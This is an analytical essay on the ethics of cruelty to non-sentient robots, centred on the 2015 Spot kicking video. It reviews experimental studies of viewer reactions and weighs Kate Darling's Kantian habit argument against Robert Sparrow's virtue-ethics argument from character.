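# Is It Wrong to Be Cruel to Robots? The Kicked Robot Dog and the Arguments It Prompted

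## The 2015 video and why it troubled people

Applied ethicists ask whether a person can act wrongly by kicking, tormenting or smashing a machine that feels nothing and, if so, what makes the act wrong. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, argues that cruelty to lifelike robots may make people crueller to animals and to one another. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that such cruelty expresses a vice, regardless of its consequences.

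People were asking whether it is wrong to be cruel to robots before the best-known example appeared in 2015. In 2004 The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?* described a Massachusetts woman who felt guilty that her robot pet, Lila, got less playtime than her other two pets, and who then turned away a buyer ready to pay $850. A video that the robotics company Boston Dynamics put on YouTube on 9 February 2015 brought the question to a mass audience.

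### The kicks

The video, "Introducing Spot", presented a four-legged robot that weighed 160 pounds (73 kg). Discover's *This New Four-Legged Robot Is Basically Invincible* estimated that it was about the size of a St Bernard. A battery powered the hydraulics that moved its legs, and it had sensors where a dog's head would be. Boston Dynamics, which Google had bought in 2013, explained very little about the robot. Ackerman (2015) complained in *Spot Is Boston Dynamics' Nimble New Quadruped Robot* that the company had offered a four-sentence description and no press release.

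In the video, Spot walks through an office, climbs a hill and goes up a flight of stairs. Somebody kicks it in the side twice, once indoors and once in a car park. The kick in the car park is hard enough that the robot has to scramble to stay up. A Mashable article, quoted in 1440 WROK's *Robo Dog Followed Me Home, Can I Keep It?*, called the kicks the most disturbing part of the video and compared the scramble to a living thing struggling to stay on its feet. Live Science's *Meet Spot* reported that the video had close to a million views after one day.

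Employees kicked the robot to show that it could regain its balance, according to *The morality of abusing a robot* (Bartneck and Keijsers, 2020). Boston Dynamics had also filmed its larger robot, BigDog, being kicked, and Vice's *People Can't Stop Kicking Robots* called the kick a signature move. Business Insider India reports that kicking is a standard test during development. The same article describes another 2015 clip, in which Google co-founder Larry Page lightly kicks Spot while a circle of onlookers laughs. Marc Raibert, the head of Boston Dynamics, later said that he had knocked robots over for the public because he felt like a "proud parent" when they recovered, and that he no longer did it. BBC News' *Boston Dynamics boss learned by unbalancing toddler* adds that he once pushed over his one-year-old daughter to see how people balance.

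### Viewers, PETA and a roboticist

Many viewers sympathized with the robot. *I saw it on YouTube!* (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel, 2020) reproduces a tweet in which someone begged the company to stop kicking "those poor robots". A Reddit user quoted in CNNMoney's *Google wants you to kick this robot puppy* knew that Spot was not sentient but still expected "a twinge of guilt after kicking it". Others thought the fuss was silly. Woollaston (2015), in MailOnline, quoted someone who asked whether it is cruel to kick a hammer, a rock or a cardboard box.

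The animal rights group PETA also commented, and its role has since been exaggerated. Altatis, in the Australian edition of the International Business Times, wrote that PETA "slammed" the video for apparently encouraging animal abuse, but the only evidence in the article is a mild statement that PETA gave to CNN. PETA said that it deals with real animal abuse every day and that "we won't lose sleep over this incident". It called kicking a robot far better than kicking a dog, then added that "most reasonable people find even the idea of such violence inappropriate", citing the viewers' own comments. In the statement, PETA did not accuse Boston Dynamics of encouraging anything. Nor does PETA seem to have responded quickly. WTKR's *Google wants you to kick its robot puppy* (2015), which appears to preserve an earlier version of the CNNMoney story, notes that the group had not yet commented.

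The most useful comment came from Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. Hot Air's *Is it cruel to kick a robot dog?* (2015) quotes him telling CNN, "The only way it's unethical is if the robot could feel pain." But he added that many philosophers had thought of animals as clockwork and had still wanted people to treat them kindly, and he warned that someone who treats a lifelike thing cruelly is more likely to treat a living thing that way. If that warning is correct, there is a moral reason not to kick Spot even though Spot feels no pain. This is in tension with his first remark, and most of the later debate is about whether cruelty to a robot can be wrong if the robot feels nothing.

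### If the robot feels nothing, who is wronged?

If it was wrong to kick Spot in the car park, it is hard to say who was harmed. Spot cannot feel a kick, its owners wanted it kicked, and it walked on afterwards in working order.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral status if there is at least some reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, compares a person with a painting. Someone might have a duty not to destroy either, but they would owe the duty about the painting to the people who own it or love it. *Moral Status*, a text from Cambridge University Press, sets two conditions. Moral agents must have obligations about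 how they treat the thing, and they must have those obligations for the thing's sake. Paintings and cars fail the second condition because they have no interests, meaning nothing can go well or badly for them.

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Sharkey was referring to it when he said the kick would be unethical only if the robot felt pain. Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing feelings, intentions or other human traits to something that may lack them. Sharkey pointed out that designers have long exploited this habit, even giving cars animal looks. Many viewers anthropomorphized Spot simply because it moves like an animal. It has no face, and Ackerman likened its noise to a bad day at the dentist. Nor is it a social robot, meaning one built to interact with people through cues such as movement, sound and expression.

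An argument against kicking Spot can be direct or indirect. A direct argument holds that the kick wrongs Spot, so it requires Spot to have moral status. An indirect argument holds that the kick is wrong for some other reason. Sharkey's warning about living things is indirect, and so is the question raised about robots like Spot by Darling, who had earlier asked workshop participants to destroy Pleo toy dinosaurs. "We have to figure out what happens to us if we kick the robots," she said in a talk reported in the MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bad effects on others can be a good reason to treat a being as if it had moral status, but they do not give the being that status.

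### Property and onlookers

Two indirect answers come to mind almost at once, and neither goes far enough.

One explanation is that people who attack robots damage somebody's property. That is true of hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia in August 2015, because its makers had not agreed to the damage. It doesn't apply to Spot, whose owners arranged the kicks, or to Page, whose company owned the firm. It also leaves out the cruelty people were complaining about. A man who kicks a dent in the office photocopier costs his employer money, but nobody calls him cruel to the photocopier. Nor could it explain any unease about someone who buys a robot dog and torments it at home, because an owner may do as he likes with his own things.

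The other answer is that the kicks upset people who saw them. This gives Boston Dynamics a reason to think about what it publishes, and the company eventually responded by including a note in a 2018 test video that the testing "does not irritate or harm the robot". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *People freaked out after robot dogs opened a door* (2018) suggested the note might have come too late. But this answer covers only kicks that upset someone who sees them. The people standing around Page were laughing, and a kick in an empty laboratory upsets nobody. The answer also seems backwards. Viewers were upset because the kick looked cruel to them, so their reaction can hardly be what made it cruel.

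Someone could accept all this and conclude that it is fine for owners to kick their robots in private. The people who asked about hammers and cardboard boxes presumably think so, and the position is consistent. Anyone who still finds the private kick objectionable needs another reason.

### What experiments show about the reaction

Researchers have tried to measure what triggers the reaction. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed each of 201 online participants one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of humans abusing a robot. Viewers rated their own anger and guilt and wrote about what they saw, while software analysed their facial expressions through their webcams. The table gives the average scores, and the facial figure is a count of brief angry expressions.

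| Robot | What happens to it | Perceived humanness | Anger | Guilt | Facial anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | A person breaks off its legs one by one | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | People kick and push it until it falls, repeatedly | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | People hit, shove and verbally taunt it | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported about the same amount of anger over the two-legged robot and the humanoid, and clearly less over the spider. They showed the most facial anger while watching the two-legged robot, which they also found the most eerie. The facial result deserves some caution because viewers of the two-legged robot averaged only 0.42 angry expressions each, which means that most of them showed none. The guilt result is also a little weaker than the write-up suggests, since the difference between the humanoid and the spider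 falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The larger difficulty is that the videos show different acts (pulling off legs, kicking and taunting) as well as different robots. With only one video per robot, the study can't separate the effect of a humanlike body from the effect of, say, mockery. Yang and colleagues treat humanlikeness as the main cause, which is plausible, but this design can't establish that. The results do count somewhat against the property explanation, because the spider drew the least anger even though the loss of its legs was probably the most expensive damage in the three videos.

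The written answers are more revealing. People who saw the spider mostly discussed whether it could feel and who owned it, and one remarked that property law already protects robots. People who saw the two-legged robot focused on the humans in the video. Some called it a moral failing to bully something that cannot fight back, and some suspected that a person who mistreats a robot would mistreat people too. Viewers thus produced rough versions of both Sparrow's argument and Darling's on their own. The answers about the two-legged robot are harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues call it a humanoid when describing their method and "four-legged" when discussing the responses.

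A later paper, *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), is almost certainly a second analysis of the same study, so it should not count as independent confirmation. It has 201 participants with the same average age, the same split of men and women and the same average anger score, to two decimal places. It adds a questionnaire on moral outlook, which sorted people by how far they put care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. The effect of robot type did not depend significantly on outlook, but the reasoning people gave did vary. Among those who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity, and who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid, roughly 40% favoured some form of protection for robots and 60% opposed it.

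Bartneck and Keijsers had earlier avoided the problem of mismatched videos by using a 2019 spoof from the studio Corridor Digital, in which engineers torment Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot. The robot was computer-generated and laid over the movements of a human actor, so the same abuse existed in two versions, one with a human victim and one with a robot. Participants saw 14 clips from one of the two versions and rated each on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required". Among the 127 people in the main analysis, abuse of the human averaged 2.40 and abuse of the robot 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both scores fall between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon".

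Bartneck and Keijsers conclude that people considered abusing a robot to be as immoral as abusing a human, but that is a strong conclusion to draw from finding no significant difference. When they put back the 39 people they had excluded, mostly for finding the footage unrealistic, abuse of the robot was rated slightly more acceptable than abuse of the human, though the difference was still not statistically significant. No participant rated both victims, so none had to compare shooting a man with shooting a robot.

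Two further clips showed the victim fighting back, and here the ratings did differ, at 3.74 for the human and 2.99 for the robot, so people were less willing to excuse the robot. Bartneck and Keijsers infer from this that viewers had condemned the earlier abuse because they saw the robot as humanlike, rather than because they thought abusive behaviour bad in itself. The inference seems doubtful, since viewers who really saw the robot as a person would presumably let it defend itself. Viewers who disapproved of the bullies' behaviour but never thought the robot had anything to defend would give these same ratings.

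Küster and colleagues used real Boston Dynamics footage. Their 160 participants each watched one video, which showed Spot or Atlas, either mistreated or left in peace, or a Roomba vacuum cleaner. The mistreated "Spot" was a later model than the robot in the 2015 video. The clip's web address matches a 2018 test of SpotMini, which has an arm, described in The Engineer's *SpotMini shows strength and decorum*. On a scale from 1 (definitely wrong) to 7 (definitely right), viewers rated the treatment of Atlas 3.13 and the treatment of Spot 3.91 on average. The rating for Spot was close to the neutral midpoint of 4, in contrast to the outrage on Twitter, but people who post about a video are not a random sample of those who watch it.

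Hardly anyone in that study thought the robots could feel pain. On a seven-point scale, where 1 meant strong disagreement, the average ratings were 1.75 for Spot and 1.50 for Atlas. Yet people who had seen Atlas mistreated thought it deserved more compassion and protection than people who had seen it left alone. Like the Reddit user who felt a twinge of guilt, these viewers cared about the machine despite knowing the facts about it, so their reaction is hard to dismiss as a simple mistake about what robots feel. It is less clear how far such sympathy restrains people. Küster and colleagues also recount earlier obedience experiments by Bartneck and others, in which people told to inflict harm were less inhibited with a robot than with a human.

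All of these studies measure what people feel and judge, not whether their judgements are right. Viewers in Yang's study were angrier about a two-legged robot than a six-legged one, although neither could feel anything. Their anger may be a response to something morally important about the people doing the kicking, or only to the robot's shape. Ratings cannot settle which, so an argument that the kick is wrong needs a reason beyond people's reactions.

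## The argument from habit: Darling, Kant and the evidence

One possible reason is Sharkey's warning that cruelty to lifelike things carries over to living ones. Philosophers had already made the same argument about cruelty to animals. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version in the eighteenth century, and Darling has adapted it to robots.

### Kant and the old dog

Kant held that people have no direct duties to animals. In his *Lectures on Ethics*, which survive only in his students' notes, he says that animals lack self-consciousness and exist "merely as a means to an end", the end being man. He still condemned a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to work. Kant argued that the man violates no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity, for "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men".

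Kant's evidence for this was thin. He cited William Hogarth's 1751 engravings, in which a child who torments animals grows up to be a murderer. He also said that butchers and doctors could not sit on English juries because the sight of death had hardened them. Hogarth invented his story, so it only illustrates Kant's claim, and the jury rule would show only that the English believed the claim too.

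In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that treating animals violently goes against a person's duty to himself, because it dulls his shared feeling of their suffering and so weakens a natural disposition that helps him behave morally towards other people. Svoboda quotes the passage in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*.

Most readers think Kant is making the same prediction, that people who are cruel to animals will end up being cruel to humans. Svoboda objects that if Kant were only making a prediction, he would be giving advice, not stating a duty, because a cold man who feels no pity can still treat everyone correctly. Svoboda reads Kant as saying that people have a duty to themselves to develop a good character, and that someone who torments an animal violates it even if he never harms a human.

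Unlike a prediction, a duty to oneself can't be proved false by how others fare later. Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, therefore argues that the usual complaint about Kant's "fragile empirical claims" applies only to the lectures. That seems slightly generous, because the claim that cruelty dulls a feeling is still psychological, although it is more modest in concerning only what happens inside the cruel person.

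Neither version obviously covers robots. In the lectures, Kant says that we have duties regarding animals when their acts resemble human acts "and spring from the same principles". A robot dog's yelp may resemble a cry of pain, but it doesn't come from pain. Kant discusses lifeless objects separately, and his main objection to destroying them is that somebody else might still have a use for them. Anyone extending his argument to robots therefore has to show that resemblance alone is enough.

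### Darling's argument

Darling first made her case in a paper for the We Robot conference in Miami in 2012, which she later revised as a chapter for the 2016 book *Robot Law*. A shorter article from the same year, Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, contains the main steps:

1. People respond to social robots as if they were alive, even when they know that they are not.
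2. The law already protects animals according to how attached people are to them, more than according to biology.
3. People who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane persons, and the same goes for people who mistreat robotic companions.
4. Society may therefore have good reason to give social robots some legal protection, even against their owners.

To support the first step, Darling describes a US military test of a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. It had six legs, like a stick insect, and lost one with each explosion. The colonel in charge stopped the test, calling it inhumane, because he couldn't bear to watch the burned machine drag itself along on its last leg. Darling also mentions owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO who put it out of the room while they changed clothes.

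Darling's best-known evidence is her workshop with Pleo robot dinosaurs. According to Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, groups of participants played with the robots for about forty-five minutes. Darling then told the participants to punish the Pleos, which made the participants uncomfortable, and finally to destroy them, which everyone refused to do. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* reports that she offered to spare a participant's dinosaur if they killed someone else's, and still nobody would. She then threatened to have all the robots destroyed unless somebody killed one. A man reluctantly stepped forward with a hatchet, and the room was silent for a few seconds afterwards.

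The workshop was a demonstration and had no comparison group. People might hesitate to take a hatchet to a charming toy in front of strangers because they are embarrassed or don't want to waste a good toy. In *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, Zuckerman reports that at a talk Darling gave at Harvard, the lawyer Andy Sellars suggested that stuffed animals would produce the same result. Darling replied that, according to the psychologist Sherry Turkle, children distinguish between robots and stuffed animals. Even if they do, that doesn't tell us whether adults would have been more willing to destroy a stuffed animal.

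For the second step, Darling points out that many Americans object to slaughtering horses for meat, though no biological difference between horses and cows justifies treating them so differently. Campaigns to save the whales attracted little interest until the public heard recordings of whale song.

In the third step, Darling turns to Kant, whose view she sums up as "if we treat animals in inhumane ways, we become inhumane persons". She says that this extends logically to robotic companions. Her most persuasive example is a toddler who kicks the family's robot pet. The parents step in partly because the robot was expensive, but also because a child who can't quite tell a robot from a cat might kick the cat next.

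The second and third steps support the conclusion independently. Legislators might protect robots simply because voters are fond of them, or they might accept the habit argument and protect robots to stop people from becoming crueller.

Darling acknowledges the difficulties of such a law. It would have to define a social robot, and she suggests a physical object that acts with some autonomy and is designed specifically to interact socially with humans. She concedes that this definition might be too broad, and that it would exclude robots that weren't designed for this but that people care about anyway, such as the one in the minefield. It would exclude Spot too. The law would also have to define mistreatment. It would limit what owners may do with their property, cost money to enforce, and perhaps discourage investment in research.

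The idea appears in at least one policy document. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence states that new technologies should not "encourage cruel behaviour towards robots" that look and act like humans or animals. This is narrower than Darling's proposal because it applies to technologies that encourage cruelty and would not stop an owner from kicking his own robot.

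### Are robots enough like animals?

Hardly anyone denies that people react strongly to lifelike robots. The disagreement is over what such reactions amount to.

Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, compares strong reactions to robots with reactions to fiction. On her account, a social robot is a mechanical object onto which people project a fictional character, and someone who pities a Roomba stuck under the sofa is pitying the character. People leave a sad film in tears and laugh about it a few minutes later. Sweeney expects distress about a damaged robot to pass just as quickly, because people know the pain is not real. If she is right, people can react strongly to robots without any lasting effect. But her claim about distress is also empirical, as Flattery points out, and she offers no measurements of how long it lasts.

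In a 2018 passage that Flattery quotes, Johnson and Verdicchio object that the comparison with animals neglects the fundamental difference "that animals suffer and robots do not".

This is a good objection to Darling's second step. Attachment may well explain why Americans treat horses better than cows, but it does less to explain why there are laws against cruelty to animals and none against cruelty to much-loved cars. Darling's own examples include laws that stop farmers from mistreating chickens, which surely exist more because people believe chickens suffer than because anybody is fond of them. Even if the law does reflect affection, that doesn't mean it should. Sweeney notes that plenty of people find tattoos distasteful, yet a liberal society doesn't ban them. She also wouldn't make it illegal to teach a child to sacrifice teddy bears, although she doesn't recommend it.

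The objection does less damage to the habit argument. Flattery replies that Kant knew animals suffer but didn't think this gave anyone a duty to them. The argument depends on a cruel person seeing a creature behave as if in pain and learning to ignore it. A person could presumably learn the same thing from a robot that whimpers convincingly. This version drops Kant's condition about "the same principles", but people can use his argument today without accepting every part of it.

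### Does mistreating robots change people?

Flattery gives the tidiest version of the habit argument. If we regularly mistreat robots that seem sentient, we become more likely to mistreat humans. We ought to avoid things that make us more likely to mistreat humans. So we ought to avoid mistreating such robots. He takes the second premise for granted, so the argument depends on the first.

Because the argument is about what people do "regularly", it barely applies to a single kick, and it gives Larry Page no reason to worry about having nudged Spot once with his foot. It applies much more naturally to an engineer who kicks robots every working day, or to a child who grows up with a robot dog and kicks it whenever he is cross.

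Sweeney's main objection is that people who hurt animals believe the animals feel it, while people who smash robots believe the robots feel nothing. Smashing robots may therefore only accustom someone to smashing things that can't feel, and that habit needn't carry over to people. She adds that children who see a parent hit a crashed laptop don't conclude that it is fine to hit humans.

In response, Flattery explains how the habit might spread anyway. A robot's lifelike behaviour triggers a moral reaction, such as a reluctance to hurt it. Someone who keeps overriding this reaction gradually weakens it, and then treats other people worse because the same reaction guides how people treat one another. He argues that people's beliefs about the robot do little to prevent this, because these reactions depend more on how a thing behaves than on what people think about it. As evidence he cites the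 Pleo workshop, and experiments by Bartneck and others in which people were more reluctant to hit or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion.

That evidence supports only the first stage of the process. It shows that people are reluctant to hurt robots they know to be unfeeling. It doesn't show that this reluctance weakens with repetition, or that someone who has lost it with robots has also lost it with people. Doctors are an awkward case for the argument. They learn to suppress a natural aversion to cutting people open, and Kant put them alongside butchers, but few patients today would expect a surgeon to be crueller than average at home. People can evidently overcome a reaction in one setting and keep it in others. Only a study of their later behaviour could reveal whether they do so with robots.

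### The evidence from cruelty to animals

Flattery thinks the best available comparison is the link between violence to animals and violence to people, and he finds significant empirical support for that link. Darling also uses this comparison. In some American states, when animal abuse is reported in a household, the authorities check whether children there are at risk.

Sweeney replies that a correlation can't establish that one kind of cruelty causes the other. Suppose children from violent homes are more likely both to hurt the family cat and to hit their classmates. Researchers would then find that children who hurt cats hit more classmates, even if hurting a cat had no effect on how a child treats people. In that case, stopping the cruelty to cats wouldn't protect the classmates. The influence could also run the other way, from violence against people to violence against animals.

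None of this makes the American policy a mistake, because a social worker only needs to know that the two kinds of abuse tend to occur in the same homes. But someone who wants to ban cruelty to robots to protect people needs to show that it causes harm to people, not just that the two are correlated. If robot abuse were merely a symptom of an aggressive personality, a ban would hide the symptom without reducing the aggression.

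Flattery accepts that research on animal cruelty has not established which way the causation runs. He argues that cruelty to animals probably affects how some people later treat humans, and that even where an underlying trait explains both, indulging the trait is likely to strengthen it. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about cruelty to animals, and applying it to robots requires a further conjecture. Writing in 2023, he knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat humans badly.

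The closest thing to a direct test in this debate concerns manners. Parents worried that voice assistants were teaching their children to bark orders, so Amazon and Google added optional features that encourage "please" and "thank you". Sweeney cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and others, which suggests that children do not carry ways of talking they practise with artificial agents into their general conversations with people. This is slight evidence against spillover, but talking to a smart speaker is very different from being cruel to a robot that flinches.

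The decisive experiment would be easier to run with robots than with animals. Researchers could randomly assign one group to mistreat a robot every week for several months and another to play with it, then compare how the two groups treat people. No ethics board would let them wait for a participant to assault someone, as Flattery says of similar research on video games, but they could measure milder behavior, such as whether participants help a stranger who drops her shopping.

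### The comparison with video games

Researchers have disagreed for decades about a similar question, whether violent films and games make people more violent. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, describes two camps that scorn each other. One, which includes many social psychologists, thinks it obvious that they do. The other, which includes many scholars of games and culture, sees little or no evidence of this and stresses that nobody has found an effect on national rates of violent crime.

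Sparrow concludes that the habit argument, which he calls the "cruel habits" argument, is of limited use for criticizing how people treat robots, because people either already believe it or won't be persuaded. He still thinks it very unlikely that the representations people enjoy have no effect on them, given how much companies spend on advertising. He also notes that roboticists who hope to teach children with robots must believe that people carry what they learn from robots into the rest of their lives, and it would be strange if this were true only of good habits.

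The research is more mixed than either side tends to admit. Flattery quotes a 2020 American Psychological Association resolution that links violent games to more aggressive behaviour and less empathy. Other studies find no such link, and aggression in a laboratory is much milder than violent crime. Sweeney goes further and says there is more evidence that video games, including violent ones, help adolescents develop. She points out that teenagers who play them tend to be closer to their families and in better mental health, but this is another correlation. Happy teenagers may have more time for games, and Sweeney can't dismiss correlations about animal cruelty and then rely on one here.

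It is also unclear how far findings about video games apply to robots. A player presses buttons, while someone who kicks a robot dog does almost what he would do to a real one. Sweeney grants that the movements are similar but thinks the experience differs, because a robot has no warm skin or blood and the attacker knows it feels no pain. She suggests that people might use robots to let off steam harmlessly. That would also be a spillover, but in the opposite direction, and she has no more evidence for it than Darling has for hers.

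### What Darling thinks now

Darling has become more cautious about the causal claim. Selinger (2021) asked her in *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots* whether her views had changed. She agreed that whether the claim is true is an empirical question and said that "we just don't have the empirical answers yet". She added that nineteenth-century animal campaigners had used the same argument without "a shred of evidence", and that it caught on partly because people were ready to believe that the lower classes beat their animals. She still expects societies to pass laws protecting some lifelike robots, for the same arbitrary reasons that led them to favour whales, but says that this may not be the best path.

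*Robots are already with us*, a BBC Science Focus column that appears to be hers, is blunter. It calls the Kantian argument a good one only if there is enough evidence for it, and says the limited research so far has produced no solid answer. In the meantime, it recommends keeping robot abuse away from impressionable children. That seems sensible because the precaution takes little effort, and children are still forming their habits and are the most likely to confuse a robot with an animal.

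A law is a more burdensome precaution, and Flattery raises a problem with passing one even though he defends the habit argument. If lifelike robots endanger people by tempting them into bad habits, it is odd to build the robots and then give them rights, when it would be simpler to build fewer of them. He proposes that designers should, other things being equal, make robots look and act as little like sentient beings as possible, with exceptions such as lifelike robots that provide care nothing else could. Sweeney warns that legal protection would get in the way of such robots, including Paro, the robotic seal that keeps dementia patients company.

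Darling herself does not always wait for the evidence before judging someone. After her talk at Harvard, she told the audience about a woman who had said she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person. Darling's answer, Zuckerman reports, was yes, and she gave it without asking how the woman treated people.

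## The argument from character: Sparrow and his critics

Darling was judging the woman's character, so she didn't need to know how the woman treated people. Sparrow has turned this kind of judgement into an argument that doesn't depend on whether the cruel person later hurts an animal or a human.

### Judging acts by character

Sparrow draws on virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle and judges acts by the character traits they express. Virtue ethicists advise people to cultivate virtues, such as kindness, and to rid themselves of vices, such as cruelty.

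A character trait is a lasting tendency, so one incident rarely proves that someone has it. Traits also include feelings and desires as well as behaviour. Kind people feel happy when they hear of someone else's kindness, and they want to help even when they can't. A man who spends his evenings happily imagining his neighbour's ruin is malicious even if he is always friendly to her. If feelings and fantasies are part of a vice, a critic can object to them without showing that they have any further effects.

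Sparrow's "Kicking a robot dog" is a single page in the proceedings of a 2016 conference on human-robot interaction. His keynote lecture there prompted a much longer paper, *Robots, rape, and representation* (Sparrow, 2017), about sex robots that look like women and can refuse consent. He argues that it would be wrong to design them for users who want to act out rape, because doing so might lead to more rapes of women and would express contempt for women. His third reason, the argument from character, is that a user who enjoyed acting out rape would show a serious defect of character.

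A user might object that he is only doing something to a machine. Sparrow replies that what an act represents depends on how the community would understand it, so the user can't change its meaning by thinking of it differently. He also asks why anyone would program a robot to refuse sex unless its refusal represented a woman's refusal. Some critics hold that fantasy lies inside a "magic circle" where moral criticism doesn't apply. Sparrow partly sympathizes, since art would be fraught if every thought it prompted counted as a real commitment. But people do condemn racist representations, and he sees no good reason to exempt sexist ones.

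### Three imagined cases

In 2020 Sparrow returned to Spot and added three cases for people whom the video had left unmoved.

In the first case, a robot dog looks much more like a real dog than Spot does, and it can flinch, cower and cry out. Its owner, who bought it for this purpose, beats it in a mounting rage and finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. In the second, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He is polite to the white robot but swears at the black one and sometimes beats it. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Sparrow thinks this would be wrong even if you never found out.

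The second and third cases are the most convincing, but in both the hostility can be toward real people. The butlers' owner can be hostile to Black people and the former partner to you, and the robots merely bring this out. In the first case, it is less clear whom the man with the bat is hostile to, and he might be fond of dogs. Sparrow describes him as enraged, which suggests a vicious temper more than a taste for suffering. Someone could therefore agree that the butlers' owner is a racist and still doubt that the man with the bat is cruel.

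To show that he could be, Sparrow needs a more general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Vices consist partly of characteristic emotions, pleasures and fantasies.
2. Only a cruel person would take pleasure in "torturing" a robot.
3. Someone who takes such pleasure therefore displays cruelty, even though the robot feels nothing.
4. When an act displays a vice, we have reason to criticize it.

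None of these steps depends on what the person does later. Suppose a man tortures his robot dog for fun and moves the next day to an island with no animals or other people. The habit argument gives him no reason to regret what he did, but Sparrow's criticism still applies. That is a large part of the character argument's appeal to Sparrow, given the unresolved debate over violent media.

### Four people who mistreat robots

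Because the argument turns on what a person feels, the same kick can be cruel or innocent depending on who delivers it and why.

An engineer who shoves a robot to see whether it recovers is doing his job, and he wants it to stay up. A vet who presses a dog's sore leg to find the fracture isn't cruel either, even though the dog feels pain. The character argument therefore gives no reason to condemn the kicks in the Spot video unless the man enjoyed the stumbling for its own sake. This is a slight problem for Sparrow's argument, which starts from the viewers' feeling that the kicks were cruel.

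In 2023 a young woman on a Saturday night out in Brisbane saw a robot dog called Stampy trotting towards her and kicked it in the head. The radio station 2SER reports in *Violence Towards Robots* that a video of the kick circulated online and that some viewers felt sorry for Stampy. Sparrow's verdict in Monash Lens' *Is it OK to kick a robot dog?* was surprisingly mild. He called her impulse "quintessentially human" and suggested that some hostility towards robots may even be a sign of a healthy democracy, as authorities increasingly use them to spy on and police people. A single kick is little evidence of a lasting trait, and she may have acted from alarm or high spirits. She still had no business damaging somebody else's robot, but that objection concerns property rather than her character.

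Sparrow has since sounded sterner, saying in Monash University's *Ethical frameworks must evolve alongside advancements in legged robots* (2026) that kicking a robot vacuum cleaner might just express frustration, while kicking a robot dog reveals something "far more troubling about our own character". This seems too strong as a general rule, since people can be frustrated with a robot dog too. The robot's dog-like shape matters only if it made the kick appealing.

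The argument best fits someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot. He isn't running a test or reacting to a fright. If he "tortures" the robot every evening, the tendency is plainly lasting.

A child is harder to judge. A four-year-old who twists a robot dog's leg to hear it yelp may be curious about how it works, or may half believe it feels pain. If she does believe this and carries on, she is in one way worse than the adult, because she is willing to hurt what she thinks is a living thing. But her character is still forming, and few people would call her cruel. Her parents should stop her mainly because she might become cruel, which is the habit argument.

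### Is it cruelty if nothing suffers?

A sceptic can reply that the second step assumes what Sparrow has to prove. Cruelty ordinarily means enjoying someone's suffering or being too willing to cause it. The man who tortures his robot dog knows that it doesn't suffer. Perhaps a decent person could enjoy doing this, as decent people enjoy knocking down skittles.

Sparrow writes that cruelty to a robot may "reveal" someone to be cruel, which could mean two things. He could mean that people who enjoy such cruelty tend to be callous towards living creatures as well, an empirical claim for which he offers no data. Or he could mean that the enjoyment is itself cruel, in which case he doesn't need data but has to explain what makes it cruel.

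The best explanation is based on what the man enjoys. Suppose he can switch off the robot's yelping and cowering. If he would enjoy the beating just as much without them, he probably likes smashing things, which isn't cruel. If switching them off would spoil his fun, he is enjoying the thought of an animal in pain. Enjoying that thought is a large part of what people dislike in a cruel man, even one too timid to hurt anybody.

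This answers the sceptic, but it also raises the question of whether the many gentle people who enjoy horror films and murder stories are vicious. Sparrow partly concedes the point, saying that someone who enjoys poring over accounts of rape and murder in true-crime books may be. Most readers of such books presumably enjoy the suspense or the puzzle, and would like a book just as much if the victim died painlessly. If so, the character argument condemns only people who relish the suffering itself, which is a much narrower conclusion than that kicking robot dogs is cruel.

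### The asymmetry thesis

Sparrow's asymmetry thesis is that people can show real vice towards robots but, with rare exceptions, not real virtue. He imagines an owner who remembers to pat a robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it in a kind voice, and he finds nothing to admire in this. In Monash University's *How to live (well) with AI* he calls patting a robot dog "a waste of time". He noticed this asymmetry in his 2017 paper but left it for later, and in 2020 he offered two reasons for the thesis.

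One of Sparrow's arguments is that apparent virtue deserves more suspicion than apparent vice. Like Aristotle, he holds that there are more ways to be vicious than virtuous, just as there are more ways to be ill than healthy, so an apparent virtue is more likely to be a sham. Overlooking a vice also does more harm than overlooking a virtue, because a bad person whom nobody notices will carry on doing damage, while a good person will probably stay good without praise. We also judge failed attempts differently. We think a hopelessly bungled murder attempt is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopelessly bungled attempt to help makes us wonder whether the helper really cared. Sparrow says cruelty to a robot is still cruelty even though it never hurts the robot, whereas kindness that can't help anyone looks less like kindness.

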